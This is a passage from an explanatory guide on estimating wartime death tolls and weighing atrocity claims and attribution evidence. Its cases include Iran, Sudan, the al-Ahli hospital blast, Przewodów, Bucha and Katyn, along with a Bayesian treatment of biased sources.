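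The official total rose to 3,519 in June, including 517 women, Anadolu Ajansı reported in *ABD ve İsrail’in İran’a saldırılarında 3 bin 519 kişinin hayatını kaybettiği açıklandı*. American strikes in July killed another 50 people, according to *Iran says 50 killed, more than 500 injured in recent US attacks* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

In November the head of the same foundation gave a much higher figure of nearly 7,200 dead in "the second and third imposed war", according to *623 niños entre los casi 7200 muertos en ataques de EEUU* (César, 2026). *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (Press TV, 2026) describes these as the two US-Israeli wars against Iran, which would include the one in June 2025. Iran had put that war's dead at about 1,060. Subtracting them leaves roughly 6,100 for 2026, or 2,600 more than the June 2026 total.

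Later strikes, deaths from wounds, newly found bodies or a wider definition of a war death could each explain part of the increase. Without a breakdown, nobody outside the foundation can tell which of these did. A model should give 3,519 as the last official total for 2026 alone, report the November claim with its date, and allow for a true number from 3,500 to 7,000. It should not cite April's near-agreement as proof that the lower figure is complete.

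HRANA listed 1,701 civilians, 1,221 military personnel and 714 people of unknown status, so civilians made up between 47% and 66% of its count, depending on how many of the 714 were civilians. The figure of 1,701 is a verified minimum. CIVIC said the same of an earlier count by HRANA's parent organisation, which listed 1,443 civilians up to 23 March.

American figures can lag too. *Pentagon Finally Counts an Iran War Death* (Turse, 2026) reports that the US military took six months to acknowledge Major Sorffly Davius's death in March, and did so only after repeated questions from a reporter.

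### Sudan, where few people are counting

Sudan's war began in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. Fighting and communications blackouts keep most reporters away, and no institution publishes a regular toll for the whole country, as Gaza's health ministry does for Gaza. Globeistan's *Sudan’s civil war has left at least 62,000 dead by our estimate* recounts that in 2024 the US special envoy told Congress that between 15,000 and 150,000 people had died.

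One of the few detailed studies, *War time mortality in Sudan* by Dahab et al., estimated 61,202 deaths from all causes in Khartoum State between April 2023 and June 2024, with a 95% interval of 22,286 to 209,151. It attributed 26,024 of these to violence, with an interval of 12,571 to 58,704. For the same months, ACLED, which monitors conflicts worldwide, recorded 20,178 deaths in all of Sudan. ACLED calls its figures for Sudan a conservative minimum.

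The larger Khartoum figure includes everyone who died, even those who would have died in peacetime, but it is often misread as the number of people the war killed. AOAV's *Invisible and severe death toll of Sudan conflict revealed* reports that mortality was 50% above its pre-war rate. If the population had stayed the same size, about 40,000 of the 61,202 deaths would have been expected without a war. AOAV also reports that more than 90% of the deaths went unrecorded, so tripling a count of recorded deaths, as the Kosovo figures might suggest, would have left it far too low.

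For 2025 the main disagreement is about deaths in El Fasher. ACLED recorded around 19,000 deaths in Sudan that year and UCDP more than 70,000. The Rapid Support Forces captured the city in October 2025 after an 18-month siege and killed huge numbers of civilians. UCDP's figure includes 60,000 deaths there, about a quarter of all the deaths it recorded worldwide that year. Members of Vesco's team explain the gap in allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026). ACLED counts only deaths it can link to a specific incident, and uses the most conservative figure when sources disagree. UCDP also accepts totals for a wider area or a longer period.

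UCDP took the 60,000 figure from Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, so the two are a single source. In *Written Testimony*, the lab's director, Raymond (2026), said that as many as 60,000 people may have been murdered in October and November. The lab relied on reports from people on the ground, Sudanese journalists, UN figures, and satellite images showing more than 150 piles consistent with clusters of bodies. Such images can confirm mass killing but can't show how many bodies are in each pile.

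The UN's figure of at least 6,000 deaths in El Fasher does not contradict the lab's estimate, because it is a minimum for the first days of the massacre. Accounts of the UN figure differ on the number of days. Raymond gives six, while CSIS's *The Sudan War in 10 Charts* gives three.

Counts for 2026 are just as far apart. The UN Human Rights Office documented at least 2,230 civilian deaths from January to October, more than 1,630 of them in drone strikes (allAfrica, *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes*, 2026). A UN-linked group of protection agencies counted about 9,749 for the same ten months, more than half of them in the Kordofan region (Diarra, *Sudan Civilian Toll Nears 10,000, Group Says*, 2026). The group's figure is over four times the UN office's, although both cover only civilians. The UN office's count is a minimum, and the difference may lie mainly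 in how much proof each organization requires.

A model asked how many people violence killed in Sudan in 2025 could answer, "At least 19,000 people were killed. The most widely used research estimate is above 70,000, but most of that comes from one assessment of El Fasher, and the true number could be between 25,000 and 100,000. These figures don't include deaths from hunger and disease."

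## Who did it, and which atrocity reports to believe

In El Fasher the main dispute is how many people the Rapid Support Forces killed. In other cases the parties disagree about who carried out an attack, or whether it happened. Getting either of these wrong can do more damage than getting a death toll wrong, because governments may retaliate against whoever they hold responsible.

### Three questions about one attack

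Atrocity reports often fail to separate whether an event happened, who caused it and whether they meant to. Bodies, a crater or a video can show that an event happened. Weapon fragments, flight paths and military records help identify who caused it. Intent depends on what the attackers knew, could see and were ordered to do.

It can take years longer to establish who carried out an attack than to confirm the deaths. When Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 crashed in eastern Ukraine in July 2014, it was clear within hours that everyone on board had died. Investigators then examined thousands of pieces of wreckage and simulated launch sites. According to the University of Newcastle, they traced the missile to a launcher that had come from Russia and stood on farmland under separatist control. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murdering the 298 people on board. The court thought the launcher's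 crew had probably meant to hit a military aircraft.

Sometimes the attacker admits responsibility at once. Israel confirmed within hours that it had bombed Nasser hospital in Gaza on 12 November 2026, and said it had targeted a senior Hamas figure, according to AFP's *Israeli strike on Gaza hospital deadliest since election* (2026). Health officials said six people had died. CNA's *Israeli strike on Gaza hospital deadliest since election* (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed the target's death by the next day. An admission can still leave the reasons for an attack unexplained. Israeli soldiers killed 22 people in a double strike on a Gaza hospital in August 2025, and Mednick's *New details but no answers a year after an Israeli strike* was still seeking an explanation a year later.

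### The argument from propaganda

Sceptics often dismiss atrocity reports with a short argument:

1. Warring parties invent atrocities.
2. This report comes from a warring party.
3. So this report is probably invented.

The first premise is true if it means that parties sometimes invent atrocities. But the conclusion follows only if most of the atrocities they report are invented, and that depends on how many real ones there are. A party has strong reason to publicise a real atrocity by its enemy, which is easier than inventing one because the evidence already exists.

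Suppose Arland's press office invents ten atrocities a year and also publicises every real one. If Borland's troops commit two atrocities that year, ten of the twelve reports are false, or 83%. If they commit 90, ten of the 100 reports are false, or 10%. The press office is equally dishonest in both cases, so knowing how dishonest it is isn't enough to estimate how likely a given report is to be false. That also requires a base rate, meaning the share of comparable reports that proved true.

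The same reasoning would discredit every denial. Warring parties deny real atrocities, so a denial from a warring party would probably be false. If Arland accuses Borland of a massacre and Borland says none took place, the reasoning implies that both statements are probably false, which is impossible.

There is no good base rate for how often atrocity reports as a whole are true, and we can't derive one from famous cases. Those cases do show how people came to believe false reports and reject true ones.

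### An invented story, a true accusation and a mixture

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. That October a 15-year-old girl, introduced only as Nayirah, told members of the US Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them to die on the floor. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story, and Amnesty International reported that 312 babies had died this way. After Iraqi forces left, reporters questioned staff at Kuwaiti hospitals and found no support for the story. Amnesty withdrew its claim in 1991. The following year the journalist John MacArthur revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to Washington. A public relations firm had helped prepare her testimony for a group funded mostly by the Kuwaiti government.

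Amnesty's report had looked like independent confirmation, but its researchers could not visit the hospitals either. The figure of 312 was precise but came without a list of names. These were reasons to doubt the incubator story, but not to dismiss everything Kuwaitis said about the occupation. Iraqi forces did torture and kill many civilians in Kuwait.

A very untrustworthy source can make a true accusation, as Germany did about Katyn. In April 1943 German radio announced that troops had found mass graves of Polish officers in Katyn forest, near Smolensk, and accused the Soviet Union of killing them. Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry was using the graves to divide the Allies, while Germany itself was murdering Jews and Poles on an enormous scale. The Soviet government replied that the Germans had shot the men in 1941. In fact, Soviet secret police had killed about 22,000 Polish prisoners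 at Katyn and other sites in the spring of 1940. Moscow admitted responsibility in 1990 and released the Soviet leadership's order for the killings in 1992.

Good evidence supported the German accusation even in 1943. The diaries, letters and newspapers found on the bodies stopped in the spring of 1940, more than a year before German troops reached the area. The Germans controlled the site and could have planted papers, but the prisoners' letters home had also stopped that spring, which the Germans could not have arranged. The Soviet account had also changed. In 1941, when Poland's prime minister asked Stalin where the missing officers were, Stalin suggested that they had escaped to Manchuria. Moscow did not accuse the Germans of shooting them until after the graves became public.

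The Germans correctly accused the Soviets of the killings at Katyn, but two details could have misled a careless reader. Much of the ammunition the Soviet killers used was German-made, and the Germans put the number of bodies there at about 10,000, more than twice the roughly 4,400 buried at the site.

In Belgium in 1914, true and false reports circulated together. German troops killed about 5,500 Belgian civilians between August and October, including 674 in the town of Dinant. The German government said its soldiers had been responding to attacks by civilian snipers. The historians John Horne and Alan Kramer later found no organised civilian resistance, and concluded that panicked soldiers had often mistaken fire from their own side for snipers. At the time, Allied newspapers also carried stories of German soldiers cutting off children's hands. The British government's Bryce Report of 1915,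 which drew on about 1,200 mostly unsworn witness statements, described both real massacres and mutilations that nobody could later substantiate.

A careful reader in 1915 could have been nearly certain of the shootings in named towns, where there were bodies, burned streets and lists of victims, while considering the stories of severed hands unlikely. After the war, books such as Arthur Ponsonby's *Falsehood in War-Time* (1928) exposed many of the false stories. Plenty of people then concluded that the massacres were propaganda too.

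### Did disillusion over 1914 affect responses to the Holocaust?

The most direct evidence comes from British officials. In August 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired the committee that coordinated British intelligence, argued against publicly endorsing reports of gas chambers. The reports reminded him of a British story from 1917 that Germany was boiling down its dead soldiers for fat. He called that story "a grotesque lie" and complained that it had led people to brush aside true accounts of German crimes, but it led him to do the same with the gas chamber reports, which were true. That month the British and American governments removed a reference to gas chambers from a declaration on German crimes in Poland.

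Public opinion is harder to interpret. In January 1943 Gallup asked Americans whether it was true that two million Jews had been killed in Europe since the war began. Forty-seven per cent said it was true, 29 per cent thought it was only a rumour, and the rest had no opinion. The real number was already well over three million, so the claim many people doubted was far too low.

The poll did not ask people why they doubted the figure. Antisemitism probably explains some of the disbelief, and so does the scale of the crime, which had no precedent in most people's experience. Many Jews in occupied Europe also struggled to believe the first reports, and some remembered the German soldiers of the previous war as comparatively decent. Disillusion over 1914 almost certainly made some officials and editors more sceptical. How much it affected the public or government actions is unknown.

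### The explosion at al-Ahli hospital

On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion hit the grounds of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where displaced families were sheltering. Gaza's health ministry blamed Israel. Israel blamed a failed rocket from Islamic Jihad, a Palestinian armed group, which denied responsibility. The explosion itself was never in serious doubt, and Bellingcat's *Identifying Possible Crater from Gaza Hospital Blast* (2023) located the apparent crater the next day. Yet Uniyal's *Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Three Years On* (2026) uses the word "hoax" in its subtitle, although people died in the explosion whether or not Israel caused it.

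The death toll is much less certain than the event.

| Source | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza's health ministry, 17 October | 500 | First announcement |
| Gaza's health ministry, 18 October | 471 | Revised toll |
| Director of al-Shifa Hospital | About 250 | Estimate from the hospital that received the victims |
| US intelligence | 100 to 300, probably near the low end | Estimate |
| Airwars | At least 63 | Victims traced through public posts and testimony |

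Human Rights Watch (2023) could not corroborate the ministry's toll, which seemed out of proportion to the visible damage. The ministry also reported more dead (471) than injured (342), which is unusual for an explosion. *U.S. Cites 'High Confidence' That Palestinian Rocket Caused Hospital Blast*, in the New York Times, reported that US officials had little confidence in their own estimate of the death toll. Airwars's figure is a verified minimum. A best estimate of about 200 deaths, with an 80% range of 100 to 400, fits these figures. If 200 is right, the ministry's toll was about 2.4 times too high. The ministry has a good record on the total deaths in whole wars, but that did not make its first figures for a single explosion reliable.

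The physical evidence counts heavily against a large Israeli bomb. Human Rights Watch measured the crater from photographs at about 90 centimetres long, 60 wide and at most 40 deep, far too small for such a bomb. The surrounding buildings were still standing. A video filmed 160 metres away captured the sound of a motor-driven munition and then a large fireball, which would fit burning rocket fuel. Palestinian fighters had launched a barrage about five kilometres to the southwest 43 seconds before the explosion. Human Rights Watch concluded that an apparent rocket, of a type Palestinian groups commonly use, had hit the grounds, but it did not determine who had launched it.

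Past behaviour doesn't settle who hit the hospital. Research citing Israeli data suggests that 10 to 20% of rockets from Gaza fail, and one failed rocket killed seven civilians there in 2021. But Israel was bombing the surrounding area that evening, and part of a type of artillery flare that only Israel is known to use had hit the hospital three days earlier.

Some of the best-known evidence for the Israeli account turned out to be wrong. An Israeli spokesman held up a still from an Al Jazeera broadcast on television and claimed that it showed the rocket that hit the hospital. Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Disinformation* reconstructed the projectile's path from two camera angles and concluded that it was an Israeli interceptor that had exploded five kilometres up and 5.7 kilometres from the hospital. Debris would have taken about 31 seconds to fall, but the hospital explosion came eight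 seconds after the interceptor exploded. *Revisiting a key video used to assess the Gaza hospital blast*, by Xiong, Melwani and colleagues, also found that the projectile had probably come from Israel and had nothing to do with the hospital explosion.

The Associated Press had relied heavily on the footage. In *New AP analysis of last month’s deadly Gaza hospital explosion*, Biesecker dropped the footage but still judged a stray Palestinian rocket the most likely cause, citing other videos of the barrage and the damage at the site. This was reasonable, but losing a key piece of evidence should lower confidence. If the probability fell from 90% to 80%, for example, a Palestinian rocket would still be the most likely cause, so readers would learn of the change only if the article gave the numbers.

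Israel also released what it said was a recording of a phone call about a failed launch. JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* (2023) describes doubts about its authenticity, and the launch site mentioned in the call did not match Israel's map, so the recording should carry almost no weight. US, French and British officials also blamed a rocket from Gaza, but Israel said it had shared its evidence with partner countries, so their agreement is only partly independent. According to KTVZ, the first US assessment reported no impact craters, although there was one.

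The main remaining objection to Israel's explanation concerns the rockets' fuel. Forensic Architecture tracked all 17 visible rockets in the barrage and found that each burned for a similar distance, then went dark about four kilometres west of the hospital. If they had used up their fuel, none of them could have caused a fireball by spilling it. The objection is serious, but it doesn't rule out a rocket that the cameras missed, or one whose warhead ignited fuel in the car park.

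Evidence from sound and wounds is also disputed. The research group Earshot analysed the sound of the projectile and thought it had probably come from the east, although its director said in WNYC's *Questions still swirl around Al Ahli Arab Hospital blast in Gaza* that he could not exclude the west. A surgeon who was in the hospital told Forensic Architecture that most of the injuries he saw came from fragments rather than burns. A nurse at al-Shifa, where many of the wounded went, told Human Rights Watch that most had second- or third-degree burns.

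Weapon fragments might have resolved the dispute. Witnesses saw Gaza's authorities collect them, and a Hamas official promised to show them to the world. Another Hamas official later said that the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". Investigators found this hard to believe, because substantial parts of a munition normally survive. Airwars still classes the cause as contested, but the evidence supports a probability of about 85% for a Palestinian rocket and no more than 3% for a large Israeli bomb. Most of the remaining probability is for a smaller Israeli munition.

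If a failed rocket hit the hospital, whoever launched it almost certainly did not mean to. Human Rights Watch still considers it unlawful to fire such inaccurate rockets towards populated areas.

### The missile in Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a huge Russian missile attack on Ukraine, an explosion killed two men at a grain facility in the Polish village of Przewodów, about six kilometres from the border. Many people suspected Russia, and some feared a war between Russia and NATO. President Zelensky said the missile was Russian, but within a day Poland and NATO said it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile fired to stop the attack.

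The wreckage came from a missile for the S-300, a Soviet-designed air defence system that both Russia and Ukraine used, so it did not show who had fired it. Polish experts put the missile's range at 75 to 90 kilometres, according to The Kyiv Independent. The nearest Russian-held ground in Ukraine was hundreds of kilometres from where it landed, and even Russia's ally Belarus was more than 100 kilometres away. The experts reportedly concluded that Ukraine had launched two missiles, and that one had strayed into Poland and failed to self-destruct.

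In September 2023 Poland's justice minister announced that prosecutors had obtained an "unequivocal" opinion that the missile was Ukrainian (The Moscow Times, 2023). Ukraine did not accept this. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine does not consider investigation into Przewodów missile crash complete* (2023), an unnamed official said that Ukraine's own commission had yet to report, but that "in any case, we are not to blame". If the inquiry was unfinished, the official had little basis for ruling out Ukrainian responsibility.

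Polish prosecutors later suspended the case, blaming a lack of Ukrainian cooperation, according to Amru's *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended*. Online.UA's *Poland suspends the investigation of missile crash in Przewodów* reported that prosecutors still lacked complete confirmation of who had fired the missile and from where. A probability of about 97% that the missile was Ukrainian allows for that missing confirmation. The two men's deaths were accidental and would not have happened without Russia's attack.

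Missiles fired in defence can also hit the defenders' own side. During a Russian drone incursion in September 2025, a missile from an F-35 fighter defending Polish airspace hit a house in Poland, according to Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026). If air defences were firing near an explosion, a model should include a stray interceptor among the possible causes.

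### The killings in Bucha

Russian troops occupied Bucha, a town near Kyiv, for most of March 2022. After they withdrew, journalists found bodies in civilian clothes along Yablunska Street, some with their hands tied. Russia's defence ministry called the images staged and said no resident had suffered violence during the occupation. It also pointed out that the mayor had not mentioned any bodies in a video recorded on 31 March, a day after Russia said its troops had left.

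The mayor's silence in a short video is weak evidence for the Russian account, and satellite images contradict it. The New York Times found body-sized shapes on the street, in the same places as the bodies, from about 11 March, when Russian troops held the town. Residents described the killings, and forensic examiners could study the bodies. By December 2022 the UN human rights office had documented the unlawful killing of 73 civilians in Bucha and was trying to confirm 105 more.

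The probability that Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha is above 99%. There is also little doubt that they meant to kill the victims who were shot at close range with their hands tied. Ukrainian officials counted more than 400 bodies in the area, but a model should not describe every death as an execution, because shelling and a lack of medical care also killed people during the occupation.

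### What each kind of evidence adds

Physical evidence is often most useful for ruling out explanations. A small crater can rule out a large bomb, and a missile's range can rule out distant launchers. But knowing who made a weapon doesn't establish who fired it, as the German bullets at Katyn and the Soviet-designed missile in Przewodów both show.

Missing evidence should count for more when the side it would help had access to the site. Suppose Israel and a Palestinian rocket initially seem equally likely to have caused the al-Ahli hospital explosion. If Israel was responsible, there might be a 20% chance that the authorities in Gaza would fail to produce weapon fragments, since the fragments would support their case. If a Palestinian rocket was responsible, that chance might be 90%. The failure to produce any would then raise the probability of a Palestinian rocket from 50% to 82%. These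 inputs are illustrative, and the missing fragments would mean little if the authorities had never reached the crater.

A change of story can make a source more or less credible, depending on the reason for it. The Associated Press explained which new video had undermined its analysis, giving readers some reason to trust its corrections. The Soviet government told Poland that the missing prisoners had escaped to Manchuria, then said the Germans had massacred them once the bodies were found, and did not explain why its account had changed.

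A claim that hurts the speaker's own side deserves extra weight when the speaker is in a position to know. Poland supported Ukraine and had little to gain from blaming it for the missile, and Polish investigators had examined the wreckage. Shortly after the al-Ahli explosion, an aide to Israel's prime minister posted that Israel had struck a Hamas base inside the hospital. He deleted the post and said he had relied on a news report. If so, the post adds no evidence beyond that report, even though it looked damaging for Israel.

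### The costs of both errors

Believing a false report can lead to attacks on the wrong party. If NATO had treated the missile that landed in Przewodów as a deliberate Russian attack, the war could have spread. After the al-Ahli explosion, protesters tried to storm Israel's embassy in Jordan, and Jordan cancelled a summit with President Biden. False reports can also make people doubt later reports that are true. Dismissing a true report can leave victims without help while the killing continues, and can protect those responsible for decades, as happened after the Katyn massacre.

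Which error is worse depends on what someone will do with the information. Acting on a report makes sense when

P(true) × harm from ignoring a true report > P(false) × harm from acting on a false one.

Suppose failing to warn a town about an approaching massacre would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. A warning is then justified if the report has more than about a 5% chance of being true. If retaliating against the wrong country would do 20 times as much harm as failing to retaliate against the right one, the threshold is about 95%. A report that is 60% likely to be true would therefore justify the warning but not the retaliation. A model should give 60% in both cases, because raising the figure to encourage a rescue, or lowering it to discourage a war, would mislead everyone who uses the answer for another purpose.

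## How much weight to give an interested source

A probability such as 60% for an atrocity report depends partly on who made the report, and in wartime most sources have an interest in what people believe. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how far a source's report should move an estimate. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

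Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report favours the claim:

likelihood ratio = P(the source makes this report, if the claim is true) ÷ P(the source makes this report, if the claim is false).

If a source would make the same report either way, the ratio is 1 and the report should change nothing, however confident it sounds.

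### From a track record to a weight

Suppose Arland's army has attacked towns in Borland 200 times and captured the town in 80 of those attacks. Arland's ministry announced a capture after 76 of the 80 successes (95%), but also after 48 of the 120 failures (40%). An announcement is therefore about 2.4 times as likely after a success as after a failure, a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.40. Before any announcement, the chance that an attacked town has fallen is 40%, and an announcement raises it to 61%.

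As with atrocity reports, the result also depends on the base rate, here the share of attacks that succeed. If Arland's army weakened and captured only one in ten of the towns it attacked, but its announcement habits stayed the same, only 21% of its announcements would be true. A model should therefore reuse the likelihood ratio from past cases but re-estimate the starting odds for each new one.

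The next table also applies the rule to silences and admissions. The figures for lost towns are invented too, and every row starts from 40%.

| What Arland's ministry does | Chance if the town changed hands | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a capture | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 61% |
| Announces no capture | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 5% |
| Admits losing a town | 40% | 1% | 40 | 96% |
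| Admits no loss | 60% | 99% | 0.6 | 29% |

The ministry's announcement of a victory is weak evidence that its side won, because it announces so many false victories. Its silence about a battle is strong evidence that its side did not win, because it announces nearly every real victory. An admitted defeat is good evidence that its side lost, but the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the ministry usually hides its losses.

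### Admissions and silences in practice

The ratio of 40 in the table applies only if an admission harms the party making it. A government asking its allies for weapons may gain from exaggerating its own losses, and officials sometimes admit a small failure to distract from a large one. An admission also covers only what it mentions. Russia's acknowledgment of more than 80 deaths from one Ukrainian strike in January 2023 made those deaths almost certain, but it was not evidence that Russia's total was low. A model should usually treat an admitted number as a minimum.

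To interpret a source's silence, a model needs to consider what the source would have published if the facts had been different. Russia's defence ministry has not published a total for its military dead since September 2022. It would have had more reason to publish a low number than a high one, so the silence is some evidence of heavy losses, though not strong evidence, because armies also keep such figures secret to conceal how strong they are.

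Ukraine's government stopped publishing national estimates of civilian casualties four days into the full-scale invasion, according to Airwars' *Documenting patterns of harm in Kharkiv* (2023). This silence is not a sign that few civilians died, even though a high toll would have helped Ukraine's case abroad. By early May 2023 the United Nations had confirmed about 8,800 civilian deaths, and Ukrainian war prosecutors thought the real toll might be ten times higher.

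### When a source knows about the discount

A likelihood ratio learned from past claims is useful only while the source keeps behaving the same way. Suppose Arland destroys 30 tanks and claims 60, and Borland's newspapers learn to halve its claims. Arland can respond by claiming 120. If readers also halved an honest ministry's claims, they would take its true figure of 30 to mean 15, which would give the ministry a reason to start exaggerating.

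*Strategic Reporting* (Gibilisco and Steinberg, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study why governments sometimes admit to violence that their supporters would find abhorrent, such as killing civilians. In the model, a government knows whether its forces have committed such violence and decides whether to admit it. A watchdog group then decides how much effort to put into investigating. The public withdraws some support if it learns of the violence, and more if it learns of a cover-up.

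Suppose such violence occurs in a share *q* of events, and the government admits it with probability *a*. After an event with no admission, the public should believe that

P(violence, given no admission) = *q*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)].

Suppose the prior probability *q* that the violence occurred is 20%, and the government admits nothing. If it always admits such violence, the probability falls to zero. If it admits half of the cases, the probability falls to 11%. If it never admits any, the probability stays at 20%, because its silence is not evidence either way.

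The government's honesty depends in turn on what others expect. Hiding violence preserves more support when people expect honesty, and the watchdog also investigates less than when people expect lies, in which case concealment gains little. Depending on how much the public dislikes cover-ups and how much the government values later support, the government may always tell the truth, never admit fault, or admit it some of the time. In the last case, governments that have done nothing wrong also lose support, because the public can't tell them apart from those hiding something.

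The model also implies that a watchdog is an imperfect check on a government. Where investigation is difficult, the watchdog finds less and the government hides more, so both tend to omit the same violence. In one of Gibilisco and Steinberg's numerical examples, violence of this type occurs in 20% of events. If the government never admits it, the watchdog documents it in 8% of events, and doubling the cost of investigating would cut that to 4%. So when neither a government nor a human rights group reports killings in a region that nobody can enter, that is poor evidence that none took place.

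Gibilisco and Steinberg do not test the model, but they discuss two cases that inspired it. In 2007, groups in India began checking an online list of clashes with Maoist rebels and produced substantially different accounts. Gibilisco and Steinberg attribute the list to the government and report that it later became less detailed, giving only annual totals for deaths. In the U.S. case, journalists published a list in 2011 of casualties from drone strikes outside active war zones, and the government released its own first count in 2016. Outside scrutiny may therefore have discouraged disclosure in India and encouraged it in the United States.

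Gibilisco and Steinberg's model predicts that popular governments will usually be less honest, yet the Obama administration began disclosing deaths when its approval ratings were relatively high. They suggest that Obama may have become more concerned about his legacy.

Russia has also tried to limit outside checks. IStories' *At Least 18,000 Russians Died in War in 2022* (2023) reports that the Kremlin "recommended" that regional governors stop publishing soldiers' obituaries. Journalists had been using local announcements like these to compile lists of the dead, so slower growth in those lists would not necessarily have meant fewer deaths.

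The model has limits as a guide to wartime claims. It covers a government's admissions about its own conduct, not inflated claims about the enemy, and it assumes that watchdogs never invent evidence. Admissions are always true in the model because the government knows what happened. Gibilisco and Steinberg note that a government unsure of the facts might admit to a wrong it had not committed, to avoid later being accused of a cover-up.

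A fixed discount is the easiest kind to exploit. A model should give recent claims more weight than old ones, especially if the government's popularity or investigators' access has changed. It should also give more weight to claims with details that others can soon check, such as names and coordinates, because exaggerations in them are more likely to be exposed.

### Estimating the bias of several sources together

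For claims about numbers, a source's track record is its reporting factor, meaning how many times its figures overstate or understate the true ones. We have such factors from past wars, but they range from about 1 to more than 10. In *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, Radford, Dai and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate the factors for Russia and Ukraine while the two were still at war.

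They collected 4,609 reports of losses and classified them by who originated each claim rather than which outlet published it. Ukrainian sources accounted for 3,858 reports and Russian sources for 247. The other 504 came from the United Nations, American and British sources, open-source investigators and others. The reports covered deaths, injuries and many types of equipment, and nearly all gave running totals rather than losses for a single day.

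The central idea of their statistical model is that

expected figure in a report = true loss × bias factor of the source.

Neither the actual daily losses nor the sources' bias factors are known, so the model estimates them together, finding values that fit the reports. Each source has a separate factor for each country and type of loss, which allows for Russian sources understating Russian deaths and overstating Ukrainian ones. When a source has published little about one type of loss, the model also uses that source's other reports to estimate the factor.

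Russian sources reported about 0.3 deaths for every Russian soldier who died, with a 95% range of 0.1 to 0.5, and 4.3 deaths for every Ukrainian soldier who died. Ukrainian sources reported nearly twice as many Russian deaths as occurred, but the range of 1.0 to 3.4 means they may not have overstated them at all. *Estimating troop losses on both sides in the Russia-Ukraine war*, a summary for general readers by Radford, Dai and colleagues, adds that both sides reported only about half of their own casualties.

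Two claims from September 2022 show how these factors work. On 21 September Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said 5,937 Russian soldiers had died. That week Ukraine's defence ministry put the number at 55,510, more than nine times as many. Dividing each claimed number by its range of factors gives a range for the true number.

| Source of the claim | Russian deaths claimed | Range of factors | Implied true number |
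|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,937 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 11,900 to 59,400 |
| Ukraine | 55,510 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 16,300 to 55,500 |

After the correction, the two claims are compatible with any number from 16,300 to 55,500. The model's own estimate for that date was 31,532.

### Why the overlap proves less than it seems to

The bias factors come from the same reports as the claims, so the overlap does not show that two sources have confirmed each other. The model compares sources with one another and has no independent count of the dead. If every true loss were twice as large and every bias factor half as large, the model would predict the same reports. So the reports can show that Ukraine's figures are much higher than Russia's, but not where the true number lies between them.

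To settle that question, Radford and colleagues assume that each source is unbiased until the data suggest otherwise, which they call a conservative belief. This assumption pulls the estimate towards a compromise between the claims. If the two September claims were the only evidence and the model treated both sources as equally reliable, its estimate would be about 18,200 deaths, roughly three times the Russian figure and a third of the Ukrainian one. If Ukraine had claimed twice as many deaths, the estimate would have risen to 25,700, even though no more soldiers had died.

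The same assumption affects the finding that Ukrainian sources showed no systematic bias about their own dead. The dataset contains only 67 reports of Ukrainian military deaths, compared with 523 of Russian ones. When there is little evidence, the estimated factor tends to stay close to its starting value of 1. The finding therefore only weakly supports Kyiv's figures, and a list of names later far exceeded the official Ukrainian toll.

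Ukrainian sources also supplied 84% of the reports. Many were probably updates to one running total, and each update repeats almost everything in the last. The model's shared bias factor partly corrects for this, but thousands of updates still contain far less information than thousands of separate counts. American and British reports don't fully solve the problem either, because both governments support Ukraine and may rely on some of its information.

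### What later evidence showed

The model was right that Russia was understating its losses. When Shoigu announced the official total of 5,937 deaths, journalists had already verified the names of more dead soldiers than that, as the BBC's Russian service pointed out in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Reporters identify 7,822 Russian soldiers killed since war in Ukraine began* (2022).

However, the model's estimates of Russian deaths were probably much too high. IStories used official mortality data to estimate that at least 18,000 Russians died in the war in 2022. Meduza and Mediazona later estimated that about 20,000 soldiers died that year, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Researchers put Russian death toll in Ukraine at over 160,000* (2025).

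The Meduza and Mediazona estimates draw on Russia's register of inheritance cases, not on either government's claims about the war. Mediazona's *At least 47,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine* (2023) explains that cases involving men, particularly younger ones, rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. Not everyone leaves property that requires a case, so the researchers estimated how often a death in each age group leads to one. If one in four deaths leads to a case, 1,000 extra cases imply 4,000 extra deaths.

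If about 20,000 soldiers died in all of 2022, the model's figure of 31,532 by September was at least 1.6 times too high. Spreading the deaths evenly over the year would put about 13,500 of them before 21 September. The actual number may have been higher, since the CIA's director had already estimated about 15,000 in July. A true number between 13,500 and 20,000 would be near or below the bottom of the overlap between the two corrected claims.

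The estimate for the end of the first year has the same problem. For 23 February 2023, the model gave 76,687 Russian military deaths, with a 95% range of 38,670 to 139,772. Meduza's *Bring out your dead* (2023) estimated about 47,000 deaths by 27 May, three months later, with a range of 40,000 to 55,000, so the true number in February may have been below the model's entire range. Journalists had confirmed about 15,100 names by February, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Journalists confirm death of 15,100 Russian soldiers in one year of war* (2023), but a verified minimum can't show that a higher estimate is wrong.

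The inheritance estimates also have gaps. The figure of 47,000 covers only men under 50, and Russian registers may omit fighters recruited in occupied parts of Ukraine. The state records leaked in November 2026 also raised estimates of Russia's total losses, so the figure for 2022 could still rise. But it would have to rise by more than half to match the model's September estimate, even if no soldier had died in the last three months of the year.

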